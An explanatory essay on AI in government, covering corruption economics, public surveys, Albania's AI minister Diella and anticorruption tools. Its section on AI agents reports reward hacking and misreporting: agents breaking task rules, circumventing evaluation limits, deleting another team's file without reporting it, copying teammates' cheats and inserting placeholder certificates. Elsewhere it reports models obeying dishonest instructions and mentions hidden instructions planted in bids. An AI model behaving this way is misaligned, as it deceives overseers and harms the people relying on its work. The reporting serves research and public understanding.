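# Could AI Systems Advise or Govern Better Than Human Politicians?

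## The question, the roles an AI could hold and where it holds them now

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that politicians and officials used to do themselves, from summarising bills to checking public contracts. Some writers, and a few candidates for office, have proposed that AI should take over political decisions as well, largely in the hope that it would be more honest. An AI system has no family to favour, no election campaign to pay for and nothing to spend a bribe on, so it might treat people more fairly than a politician does. The usual reply is that whoever builds the system, supplies its information or types the question can steer the answer. Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, says in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that chatbots are not easily tempted by money, power or glory, but carry biases from their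 training data and their programmers' assumptions.

Both claims are true, but they settle less of the question than either side tends to think. The alternative to an AI system is a country's actual officials, some of whom take bribes and all of whom can be flattered or misled. The answer also depends a good deal on how much power the system gets.

### Four roles

Suppose a ministry wants to build a forty-kilometre road and has bids from five construction firms.

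An AI system used as a research tool reads the five bids, puts their prices and schedules into one table, looks up how late each firm finished its last roads and drafts a summary. Officials compare the bids and choose the winner. An AI adviser does the same research but also recommends a winner. It might recommend the second-cheapest firm because the cheapest abandoned two earlier contracts, and the minister may follow or ignore the advice.

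In the third role, a decider subject to human review, the system picks the winner. The contract takes effect only after an official has checked the choice and signed, but that official starts from a finished decision instead of five bids and needs a reason to overturn it. An AI governor's award binds the ministry and the firms as soon as it is issued, without anyone's signature. A losing firm can only complain afterwards, to a court or to whoever runs the system.

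These roles are less distinct in practice than on paper. A minister who always follows the adviser has handed over the decision, even if it is still legally the minister's. The same is true of an official who signs every award without reading it. Even the research tool has some power, because if its summary leaves out a road that a firm finished three years late, the delay cannot count against that firm.

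### How a language model works

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which are AI systems that produce text, such as Gemini, Grok, Claude or ChatGPT. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, websites and other writing. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction to make later ones slightly more accurate. The model picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning this way, along with whatever slant the texts have. The developer then fine-tunes the model on human ratings. People compare answers, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

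Once the model is in service, the company or ministry that operates it writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The operator might instruct the model to answer formally, for example, or to say nothing about pending court cases. The user then submits a question and any supporting documents, in this case the five bids. The model produces its answer from all of this.

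Someone who wants the road contract to go to a particular firm can therefore try to change the training text, the ratings, the system prompt, the documents or the wording of the question. Different people control these. A bidder can doctor its own bid but has no access to the system prompt. The operator can rewrite the system prompt in a minute, possibly without anyone at the ministry noticing.

### Corruption, bias and manipulability

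Corruption, bias and manipulability are different faults that people confuse in everyday speech. Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, as when the official awarding the road contract takes five per cent of the price and picks the firm that paid it. Bias is a systematic lean in decisions, either towards a political view or against a group of people. An official who sincerely believes that firms from the south do poor work, and marks all of them down, is biased without being corrupt. Manipulability is how easily someone can change a decision-maker's output by means other than good reasons, such as a forged safety record or a well-timed compliment.

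A language model has no private gain to seek, so only the people around it can be corrupt. But it can be biased or manipulated just as the official can. Replacing the official with a model could trade corruption for manipulation, because a firm that can no longer bribe the official may spend the same money on deceiving the system.

### From philosopher-kings to chatbot candidates

People wanted rulers without private interests long before computers existed. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato argued that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers. He reasoned that ruling, like navigating a ship, is a skill that depends on knowledge, and that few people have it. He did not trust knowledge alone to keep rulers honest, so the guardians of his ideal city were to own no gold, land or private houses, and to hold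 even their families in common. These rules were meant to leave no guardian with a household to enrich, and a machine has no household to begin with.

Technocracy, or rule by technical experts, is a related modern idea. In the 1930s, a US movement of that name wanted engineers, rather than politicians and businessmen, to run the economy. Several countries have since put unelected economists in charge for a time. The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026) likens rule by algorithm to technocracy because both would draw their legitimacy, or right to rule, from results. An elected government's legitimacy comes from the procedure that put it in office.

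Most AI candidates of the past decade made a different promise. In 2017 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and another, Sam, appeared in New Zealand. Sam's makers trained it on political databases, social media and local news, and advertised it as "truly neutral" (Nasi, 2025, *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?*). They hoped to enter it in the 2020 general election, but the project failed before then. In Denmark an artist collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The collective trained it on the programmes of fringe parties since 1970 to speak for Danes who do not vote, but did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Andrew Gray, a human candidate for the UK Parliament in Selby and Ainsty, used machine learning to find points of agreement among residents' opinions and promised to keep using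 this method to decide his votes if elected. He won 99 votes, 0.3% of the total.

César Hidalgo, a physicist by training, proposes replacing politicians with digital twins, one for each citizen. Each twin would model its citizen's preferences, and the twins could vote on many questions at once. Lechterman objects that the experts who design the algorithms would then be the kingmakers, and that citizens would probably have to elect those experts, which would bring back representation.

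Sam, Leader Lars and the digital twins were meant to reflect what people want more faithfully than a politician does, whereas Plato's philosopher-king is supposed to know better than the people. An AI system could be good at one job and bad at the other. For example, it might predict very well whether a road will flood but not whether the villages along the route want a road.

### What surveys find

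The most quoted figure on public opinion comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, which found that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In China, 75% of respondents were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against. The polling took place in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. The Jakarta Post repeated the figures in July 2026 without their date.

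Respondents were asked how they felt about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". This wording matters because it ties AI to having fewer politicians, which can be popular in itself. Italians had voted by more than two to one to shrink their parliament only four months before the survey, and 59% of Italian respondents supported the algorithm. Respondents also had to assume that the algorithm would serve them, and were told nothing about who would build or own it. The answers ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against, with no "don't know" option. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour.

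IE University surveyed 2,769 adults in eleven countries, recruited from online panels. If it divided the sample evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, and each national figure could be off by six points either way. The 51% also matches a plain average of the nine European results, in which Estonia counts for as much as Germany; weighting them by population gives roughly 50%. The safer reading is an even split with large gaps between countries. Two thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69% of Britons opposed it. Opinion also differed by age, with over 60% of those aged 25 to 34 in favour and a majority of those over 55 opposed.

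Two years earlier the share had looked much smaller, at one in four. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) announced that result, which came from a January poll of 2,500 adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). But the 2019 respondents were asked whether AI should make important decisions about running their country, a bigger step than giving it some seats in parliament, so the two surveys do not show that support doubled.

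Other answers from 2021 help explain the appeal. When asked what would most improve their belief in democracy, both Europeans and Americans put ending corruption first. About a third of Europeans would rather have an AI system than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or work visa, but they had just read that AI is often more accurate than humans, which may have raised that share.

Newer polls show less support for handing power to AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. Sixty per cent said AI should play no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country, while 23% would accept a small role and 4% a big one. Yet 70% would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and the same share would let it search for financial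 crimes.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by algorithm?*, come closest to testing the difference between an adviser and a governor. They asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament (MPs) make better decisions and about AI or robots that decide in their place. Respondents in both countries were cautious, and they preferred AI that helps MPs. Resistance to delegation was especially strong in the UK, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Democracy by algorithm*. In a later study of the same two countries, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), they found people fairly open to AI for routine administration but less so where decisions are complex or involve discretion, which is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes the rules allow, such as which of five road bids to accept.

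### Who uses AI in office in late 2026

No chatbot sits in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, although a headline in *AI arrives in Parliament* (Sandle, October 2026) referred to Sweden's "chatbot lawmakers". The phrase almost certainly goes back to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, June 2026), a study of texts that human politicians submitted. The researchers took Swedish motions (members' written proposals) and British written statements from before the chatbot era, had language models write their own versions from summaries, and trained a classifier to tell the human texts from the AI-written ones. Then they ran the classifier on newer texts.

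In the 2025–26 session, about 9% of the Swedish motions contained at least one paragraph that the classifier marked as AI-written. The share was 15% for British statements in the first four months of 2026. None of the texts disclosed AI use. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) puts the Swedish total at around 300 motions in a year.

Some of these will be false alarms. The same test flagged 1% of Swedish motions from 2021–22 and just over 2% of British statements from 2021, when hardly any politician could have used such a tool. The Swedish share excludes motions shorter than 2,000 characters. Suvanto and colleagues also ran a stricter test, with almost no false alarms, that classified whole texts instead of single paragraphs. It flagged 6.5% of the Swedish motions and 2.1% of the British statements. Both tests show a rise over time, so the trend is more reliable than any single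 percentage. The classifier cannot show whether a member or an aide used the chatbot, or how much of the thinking came from it. A motion also doesn't bind anyone until the chamber votes for it.

Most other known cases also fall under the two weaker roles, research tool and adviser. The first four below come from Han (2026), *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

- South Korea: President Lee Jae Myung published an answer from Google's Gemini to support one side of a legal dispute.
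- United States, White House: President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," and declined to say how.
- United States, Senate: Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes.
- United States, House of Representatives: Anna Paulina Luna's staff left text from Anthropic's Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.
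- United Kingdom: an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked ChatGPT for comments on a speech draft in November 2026, and Downing Street denied using the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).
- Parliamentary services: the US Congress has software that shows how a bill would change existing law, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies searches large volumes of documents with a system called Ulysses, and Estonia's parliament transcribes its meetings with one called HANS, as Nasi lists.
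- Albania: an AI system named Diella has held the title of minister for public procurement since September 2025.

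## How bribery works and which steps a machine would remove

A firm that pays a bribe is buying a decision, and it will pay whoever can deliver one. Nobody can bribe an AI minister for public procurement such as Albania's, but a firm could still bribe the people around it. How much corruption a machine would prevent depends on which parts of an ordinary bribe need an official and which would work just as well on those people.

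### Why officials take bribes

In a 1988 book, the US development scholar Robert Klitgaard summarised the conditions for corruption as C = M + D − A, or corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. He repeated the formula in *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998). For the forty-kilometre road, the ministry has a monopoly because no other body can award the contract. The official in charge has discretion because several of the five bids meet the requirements. Accountability depends on whether an auditor, a court or a losing bidder can make the official explain the choice.

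Nobody can measure these three things on one scale, so the formula is really a checklist. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard’s Misleading “Corruption Formula”* calls it "affirmatively misleading". One weakness is that the formula treats discretion only as a danger. An official without any discretion would have to give the road contract to the cheapest firm that met the written criteria, even if the official knew the firm was about to go bankrupt. Klitgaard himself asked governments to clarify official discretion, which is a more modest aim than abolishing it.

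He also called corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". Two economists, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, had already worked on that calculation. In a simple version, a firm offers the official a bribe b. The chance of detection is p, and F is everything the official then loses, such as salary, pension and fines, with a value in money for any time in prison. If the official keeps the bribe only when nobody finds out, accepting it pays when

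(1 − p) × b > p × F

Suppose the bribe is €50,000, the chance of detection 5% and the loss if caught €400,000. The expected gain is 95% of €50,000, or €47,500, and the expected loss is 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, so the bribe pays. If better auditing raises the chance of detection to 15%, the expected gain falls to €42,500, the expected loss rises to €60,000, and the bribe no longer pays. The break-even chance of detection is b ÷ (b + F), where b is the bribe and F is the loss, or about 11% here.

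A government can also raise F without changing the detection rate. At 5% detection, F would have to exceed €950,000 to deter this bribe. Higher pay is one way to raise it, because an official with a well-paid job has more to lose. Becker and Stigler proposed combining higher wages with monitoring, and recovering the expense by charging recruits an entrance fee.

This calculation leaves out conscience. Klitgaard allows for "saints who resist all temptations" and for honest officials who resist most of them, and such an official would turn down the €50,000 even at 5% detection. One way to include them is to add to the right-hand side a moral cost, which is the amount of money it would take to make up for feeling like a crook. In the first example, any official whose moral cost is above €27,500 refuses the bribe.

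### What disappears and what moves

An AI governor awarding the contract would have no use for the €50,000 and no relatives to favour. Nobody could threaten it with a beating, a scandal or a transfer to a remote province. It also wouldn't demand money from a firm that deserved to win anyway, which is how bidders often experience corruption.

These gains are largest for petty corruption. Klitgaard's list of corrupt acts includes "speed money", the small payments people make to get an official to handle their case sooner. If hundreds of clerks each expect a banknote before they stamp a form, a system that issues the permit automatically leaves the applicant with nobody to pay. Even Transparency International's *Bribes for bias*, which is mostly a warning about AI, accepts that putting government services online reduces officials' discretion and therefore their opportunities for corruption.

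But replacing an official with software also removes the official's reasons to refuse a bribe. Software has no pension to lose and no conscience, so someone who gains access to its settings meets none of the resistance that an honest official would offer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest one way to recreate a penalty. Maritime law lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they argue that courts could similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent that does harm and has no traceable owner. The seizure could compensate a victim, but it would deter corruption only if someone who could have prevented the harm stood to lose by it. A ministry's system, unlike those agents, already has identifiable people behind it.

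The official's discretion passes to these people. Whoever writes the criteria can demand ten years' experience with a type of bridge that only one firm has ever built. Whoever chooses the data can leave out the register of late completions. A technician who maintains the system can change its system prompt on the morning of the award and restore it in the afternoon. If the minister can override the result, cancelling every award to the wrong firm works almost as well as choosing the right one. And the inspector who certifies that the asphalt is as thick as the contract requires is as open to a bribe as before, because the software's job ended with the award. (A bidder may not need an insider at all if it can hide instructions to the model in its own bid, and a government that owns the system can have it rigged without paying anyone.)

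A single bribe can also be much larger. Suppose the ministry awards forty contracts a year, and a construction group used to pay a €50,000 bribe for each. One technician now controls the settings for all forty tenders, so the group can offer that technician €2 million without spending more than before. With F still at €400,000 and detection at 5%, the technician's expected gain is €1.9 million and the expected loss is €20,000. At 15% detection, which was enough to deter the official, the expected gain is €1.7 million and the expected loss is €60,000. The bribe stops being worth taking only if detection exceeds 83%, or if F exceeds about €11.3 million with detection at 15%.

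Bribing one technician is also safer for the construction group than bribing forty officials. If each bribe has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of forty does is 87%. Transparency International notes that a corrupted algorithm might affect millions of people, compared with perhaps a hundred for a bribed official. It adds that a bribe to an official usually buys an exception to the rules, while a bribe to a developer can change the rule for everyone. Fewer people work close enough to the decision to report the corruption, and companies often keep their code and training data secret. These differences make the bribe more valuable and less likely to be detected.

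But a ministry can raise p again, in ways it couldn't with forty officials. It can require two people to approve every change to the system and keep a log that neither can edit. It can also rerun last year's tenders with the firms' names swapped to see whether the winner changes. An auditor can't run that test on an official, who will remember the case. Automation leaves fewer people worth bribing but makes each of them far more valuable to a briber, so it reduces corruption only if the ministry watches them much more closely than it watched the officials.

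With an AI adviser, the minister still awards the contract and can still take the €50,000. But the advice can help if the ministry has to publish it before the minister decides. A minister who then picks another firm has to give a reason, and journalists and losing bidders know which awards to look into first.

### How delegation changes the person who delegates

In Klitgaard's terms, a machine mainly affects discretion and accountability. It may also weaken moral reluctance to cheat, because people who would not cheat themselves may let a machine do it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one US cent per point. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant earned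 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Lying carried no penalty, so if people weighed only the gain against the penalty, everyone would have cheated.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. People in one group reported the rolls themselves, and those in the other three had a simple computer program report them.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
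|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By rules: stating which number the machine should report for each roll | about 75% |
| By examples: choosing one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| By goals: setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that someone who writes rules has to state the lie ("if the die shows 1, report 6"), while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, describes a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

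The 15% needs careful reading, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest, and only between a third and a half of those people asked for maximum profit. The stakes were also low. Participants could gain at most 25 cents and nobody obviously lost by the lie, whereas an official who rigs a tender risks prison. Still, the same mechanism could easily work in a ministry. An official who would never falsify a firm's score might tell the system to favor "trusted partners" and let it work out which firm that means. On this evidence, a ministry that wants honest tenders should make officials write explicit rules and be wary of systems that accept a vague goal.

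Corrupt officials often need help from subordinates, who may refuse. To test whether machines would refuse too, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave them to language models and to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In a second game, where undeclared income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. Most people gave up money rather than carry out a dishonest order. A minister who used a model like this instead of a subordinate would avoid the risk of the subordinate refusing or going to the newspapers.

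The models in these tests (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old, and the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. Adding a strict ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best against the cheating. General reminders about fairness were much less effective, except with GPT-4. In a ministry, however, the person who could add the ban may be the one who wants the cheating done.

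Some findings are more favourable to machines. In the die-roll game, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a person. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, because a typed order stays on a server and a nod to a subordinate is not recorded. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation can improve behaviour in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps people choose better when they have to settle on a policy in advance and will suffer themselves if it fails. Few tenders are like that, since an official who rigs one seldom suffers from the poor work that results.

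### AI agents that cheat without a bribe

The software described so far does what people set it up to do. This is less true of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers train them by rewarding success, and agents sometimes achieve the rewarded result by breaking the rules of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

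The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat. It runs each model through 25 scenarios several times and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared storage system deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

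Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it sells private ones to the same developers. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Error of that size still cannot explain a gap between 1% and 60%. A ministry's choice of model could matter more than whether it uses a model or an official, but nobody has tested officials on the same scenarios.

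Government testers have seen the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set limits, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to get around those limits. Each model did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's term "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

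Cheating can also spread, much as bribery does in an office where everyone knows that the boss takes money. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and only forbidden code could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

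Rejecting a cheat did not always stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start on its own in a government office.

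An AI agent handling procurement, ordered to close every tender within thirty days with no documents missing, might enter a placeholder where a firm's safety certificate should be. The tender closes on time and an unsafe firm wins, just as if it had paid a bribe. But nobody has abused their office for private gain, so this is not corruption in the usual sense, and the firm may not know why it won.

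Bigger fines and longer prison sentences can deter officials but not AI agents, so agents need a different remedy. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheater and had no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two such messages. Most of the agents that copied a cheat had rarely cheated when they worked alone, so a ministry that finds one agent honest in a test still does not know how forty will behave once they can read each other's awards.

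## What happened when governments used AI against corruption

Albania was the first country to give an AI system the title of minister, and assigned it public procurement. More than a year after its appointment, the system is not known to have judged any bids. Brazil, Ukraine and parts of China have used AI with less publicity, to pick out suspicious contracts or officials for human investigators.

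### Albania appoints an AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people navigate the site and obtain official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems under the prime minister's authority, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

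On 11 September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his cabinet. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described Diella's main task as assessing each submission independently and objectively. Taken literally, that description would make Diella an AI governor, or at least a decider subject to human review. The government did not say who would supervise the system or how it would prevent tampering.

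Albania's human politicians had a poor record on corruption. Several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and a former president was in prison on corruption and money-laundering charges. Belinda Balluku, who was then deputy prime minister and ran the ministry that builds Albania's roads, now faces trial too. According to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026), the public contracts in her case are worth €400 million.

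The opposition argued that Diella's appointment was unconstitutional. Article 103 of Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only citizens are eligible for parliament. The president's decree partly avoided this problem by appointing Rama as prime minister and making him directly responsible for Diella, so a human still holds the legal duty.

A week after the announcement, the government had the avatar address parliament from two large screens. It said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability and transparency. It also said that it had no citizenship, but no personal ambition or interests either. This was a fair point about its motives, but the objection was about its eligibility. Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker closed the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted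 the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. They also said Diella would help the government hide corruption, but *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) noted that they did not explain how. One Facebook user predicted that the stealing would continue, "but now the blame will go to Diella".

### The case against the agency that built it

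In December 2025 Albania's Special Prosecution Office (SPAK) made public an investigation into AKSHI's own tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported accusations against eight people. Prosecutors say two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, created a criminal group to manipulate the tenders through means including violence and hostage-taking. Both men escaped arrest at first, but Le Courrier des Balkans reported in July 2026 that Beqiri was under arrest in France. AKSHI's long-serving director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were put under house arrest.

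According to prosecutors, the agency's officials steered contracts to the group and received kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025. The kidnappers allegedly threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises these findings from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

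By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged Karçanaj, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. In Albania prosecutors notify suspects of charges during an investigation and decide later whether to send the case to trial. Karçanaj is accused of violating the equality of bidders in tenders as part of a structured criminal group. The authorities had also ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash by mid-August. Karçanaj was still under investigation on 17 November 2026, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). By then the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, and she may not leave the country.

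AKSHI's staff would have controlled Diella's criteria, data and software. If the charges are true, Albania was about to transfer control of its tenders from corrupt ministries to a corrupt agency. Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone tampered with Diella, and its development was not among the suspect tenders.

The alleged kidnapping suggests another limit of AI governors. The target was a competitor who had used his right to appeal, and better software at the ministry would not have protected him. Such software might even have made this kind of violence more attractive, since criminals who can't threaten an AI can still threaten the other bidders.

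### What Diella has done so far

Diella's known work as a minister consists of public appearances. It has spoken at international conferences, as Jakes, in the *New York Times*, reported in January 2026, and in November it presented a new procurement model by video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. (An actor, Anila Bisha, has meanwhile taken the government to court, alleging that it used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.)

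Actual procurement work is still some way off. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, on the government's news site. A 7 October headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports her promise of a start "within autumn" but doesn't give the year. She can hardly have meant 2026, because on 17 November Rama said the government was only now ready to begin building the new electronic system.

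Rama was presenting a plan to let ministries buy through one specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator. In his speech, published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* by the government's Media and Information Agency, he said AI would help analyse risks and draft tender documents. Firms would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices, because Diella would pull their records from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also monitor technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. But according to the government's summary, decision-making "will remain human".

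The promise in September 2025 was that Diella would assess every bid by itself, but on paper it has become an AI adviser and research tool. Rama may not have given up the original idea, since 24 Orë's *Rama* reported earlier in November that he was aiming for a procurement process run entirely by AI. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that the government is also planning a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

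Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement had already improved. Contracts that officials negotiated directly, without a public call for bids, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these numbers are right, ordinary reforms achieved a good deal before the government used Diella in procurement. But the figures only show whether a competition took place on paper. A tender still counts as competitive if three firms agree beforehand who will win, or if the criteria were written for the winner.

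### Tools that flag suspicious contracts

Rigged tenders often leave traces in data even when the paperwork is in order. Tirana Times reported, for example, that firms that won AKSHI contracts tended to have very high net profit margins. Software could compare these margins across thousands of suppliers and send the most unusual cases to an investigator, without having any power over who wins contracts.

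Brazil's federal audit court has used a tool of this kind, named Alice, since 2017. It reads new tender notices every day and emails auditors about those with warning signs, such as conditions that would shut out most bidders. Its main advantage is that auditors can question a tender before the government signs a contract. However, the number of tenders they stop doesn't indicate how many rigged ones Alice missed.

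Better evidence on detection comes from Brazilian towns. For years the federal government chose by lottery which municipalities to audit, so auditors' expectations about where they would find corruption did not skew the results. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict the audit results from municipal budgets. In their simulations, auditors who followed the model would have found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery did with the same number of audits. However, a lottery is a weak baseline because it uses no information about the municipalities. Mayors might also learn to avoid detection by the model by rearranging their budgets, which would not help them avoid a lottery.

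Ukraine's public bodies buy through an electronic system called ProZorro, which publishes nearly everything about each tender. The anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine runs Dozorro, a site that monitors these tenders. Early automatic checks used fixed thresholds, which buyers could learn to stay under. In 2018 the group added a model trained on experts' judgements of about 3,500 tenders. Civic organisations examine the tenders it flags as risky and file complaints. The group reported that the model found 26% more tenders with an unjustified winner, 37% more with an unjustified disqualification and about four times as many with signs of collusion. These figures come from the developer and count suspicions rather than convictions. Dozorro can't cancel a contract, so even a good complaint depends on a state body being willing to act on it.

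China's "Zero Trust" system targeted officials rather than tenders and had far more data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. The South China Morning Post reported in February 2019 that it could search more than 150 government databases for signs such as an unusual property transfer or a relative's sudden wealth. It could also use satellite images to check whether a road the government had paid for existed. Since 2012 it had flagged 8,721 officials for misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The newspaper gave no figure for false accusations, so the system's accuracy is hard to judge.

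Only about 30 counties and cities tried Zero Trust, and several switched it off. Some officials argued that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases, and one of the researchers suggested that local governments were uncomfortable with the technology. Privacy is a serious objection to a system that searches family records, but it also gave the people under investigation a convenient argument against the system. The system gave poor explanations for its conclusions, so a human investigator had to rebuild each case.

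The three tools differ most in who can turn them off. An audit court separate from the ministries runs Alice in Brazil, and a private organisation in Ukraine works from public data without needing any ministry's permission. Zero Trust depended on local governments that had good reason to fear it. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but a government that wants its detection tool to last should probably not give control of it to the offices being monitored.

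### What electronic procurement changed

Many more countries have moved their tenders online without using AI. Electronic procurement lets firms download documents and submit bids online, so bidders no longer have to visit an office where officials might withhold the papers or rivals might intercept them. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande, 2016) examines its effect on public works in India and Indonesia. Regions adopted the systems at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in regions that had switched with changes in those that had not yet switched.

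They found no evidence that governments paid less. But road quality improved in India, and Indonesian projects had fewer delays. Winning firms came more often from outside the region, which suggests that the systems helped better contractors compete. For the forty-kilometre road, the benefit might be a sixth or seventh bid from a competent firm that previously had no chance. The price might be much the same as before, in which case a ministry that looked only at prices would conclude that the reform had failed.

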